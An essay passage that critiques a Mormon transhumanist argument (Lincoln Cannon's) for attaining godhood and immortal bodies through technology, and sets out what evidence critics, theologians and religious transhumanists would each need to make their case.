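1. God wants us to use the means he has ordained to take part in his work.
2. Science and technology are among those means.
3. God's work is to help each other attain godhood.
4. A glorified, immortal body is an essential attribute of godhood.
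5. So God wants us to use science and technology to attain godhood and such a body.

A Mormon could accept all four premises and still doubt the conclusion. An aeroplane that carries missionaries to Brazil is technology that helps with God's work, but it doesn't follow that technology will supply everything God has promised. God may intend to provide the immortal bodies himself. Cannon needs a further premise that providing them is one of the tasks left to humans.

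Mormonism makes that premise easier to believe than Catholicism does. If God works through natural laws and wants people to grow into gods, there is no sharp line between a miracle and very good engineering. Leo's warning about the serpent therefore has less force in Mormonism. Cannon still recognizes a wrong way to become a god, and told the association's conference that people should become the kind of God who raises others, not the kind who "would raise itself above others" (Cannon, 2013). The biologist at Faggella's symposium, who expected only a select few to merge with AI, would fail that standard.

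The likeness can count modestly in the idea's favour. It gives Mormons a reason to be interested in life extension and gives engineers a moral tradition older than their industry. Patheos' *Religious Transhumanism 5* reports that Cannon regards religion as a powerful social technology, with both risks and opportunities. Someone who shares this view can value a congregation for helping to make people compassionate, even before deciding whether to believe in resurrection.

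A more ambitious use of the comparison would be to treat the likeness as evidence. If a nineteenth-century prophet and a twenty-first-century engineer both foresee immortal bodies, their agreement would be impressive if they had reached the idea independently, as when two witnesses who have never met describe the same thief. Cannon himself says that transhumanism has partly religious origins, and the more the engineers learned from religion, the less their agreement with it confirms.

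### What would count as success

Political critics need to find decisions that the belief explains and ordinary motives don't. Good examples would be a company that gave up a profitable product to hasten its own successor, or a legislator who dropped a safety bill after hearing that succession was destiny. Minutes and emails from inside the companies would be better evidence than more podcast quotations. The critics would then have to show who gained. They don't have to show that the belief is false or that it came from Christianity, and trying to would involve them in a lot of unnecessary argument.

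Theologians need different arguments for different audiences. To persuade fellow believers, they need to show from scripture and tradition that God gives eternal life and that people go wrong when they try to manufacture it. They also need to say where medicine ends and manufacture begins. Other people won't accept the word "counterfeit" unless they first accept that God-given eternal life exists. To persuade an atheist, a theologian would need to point to harm that an atheist can see, such as a son neglecting his dying mother because he expects to bring her back.

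Religious transhumanists have the most to prove, since for them to be right, God must exist, the technology must work, and God must want it used for this purpose. They also have to show that the religious and technological hopes are for the same thing. Mormons hope to live forever with their families, whereas Moravec expected uploads to share memories until they were hardly separate people. A believer hoping to see her husband again might not accept Moravec's future as what she was promised.
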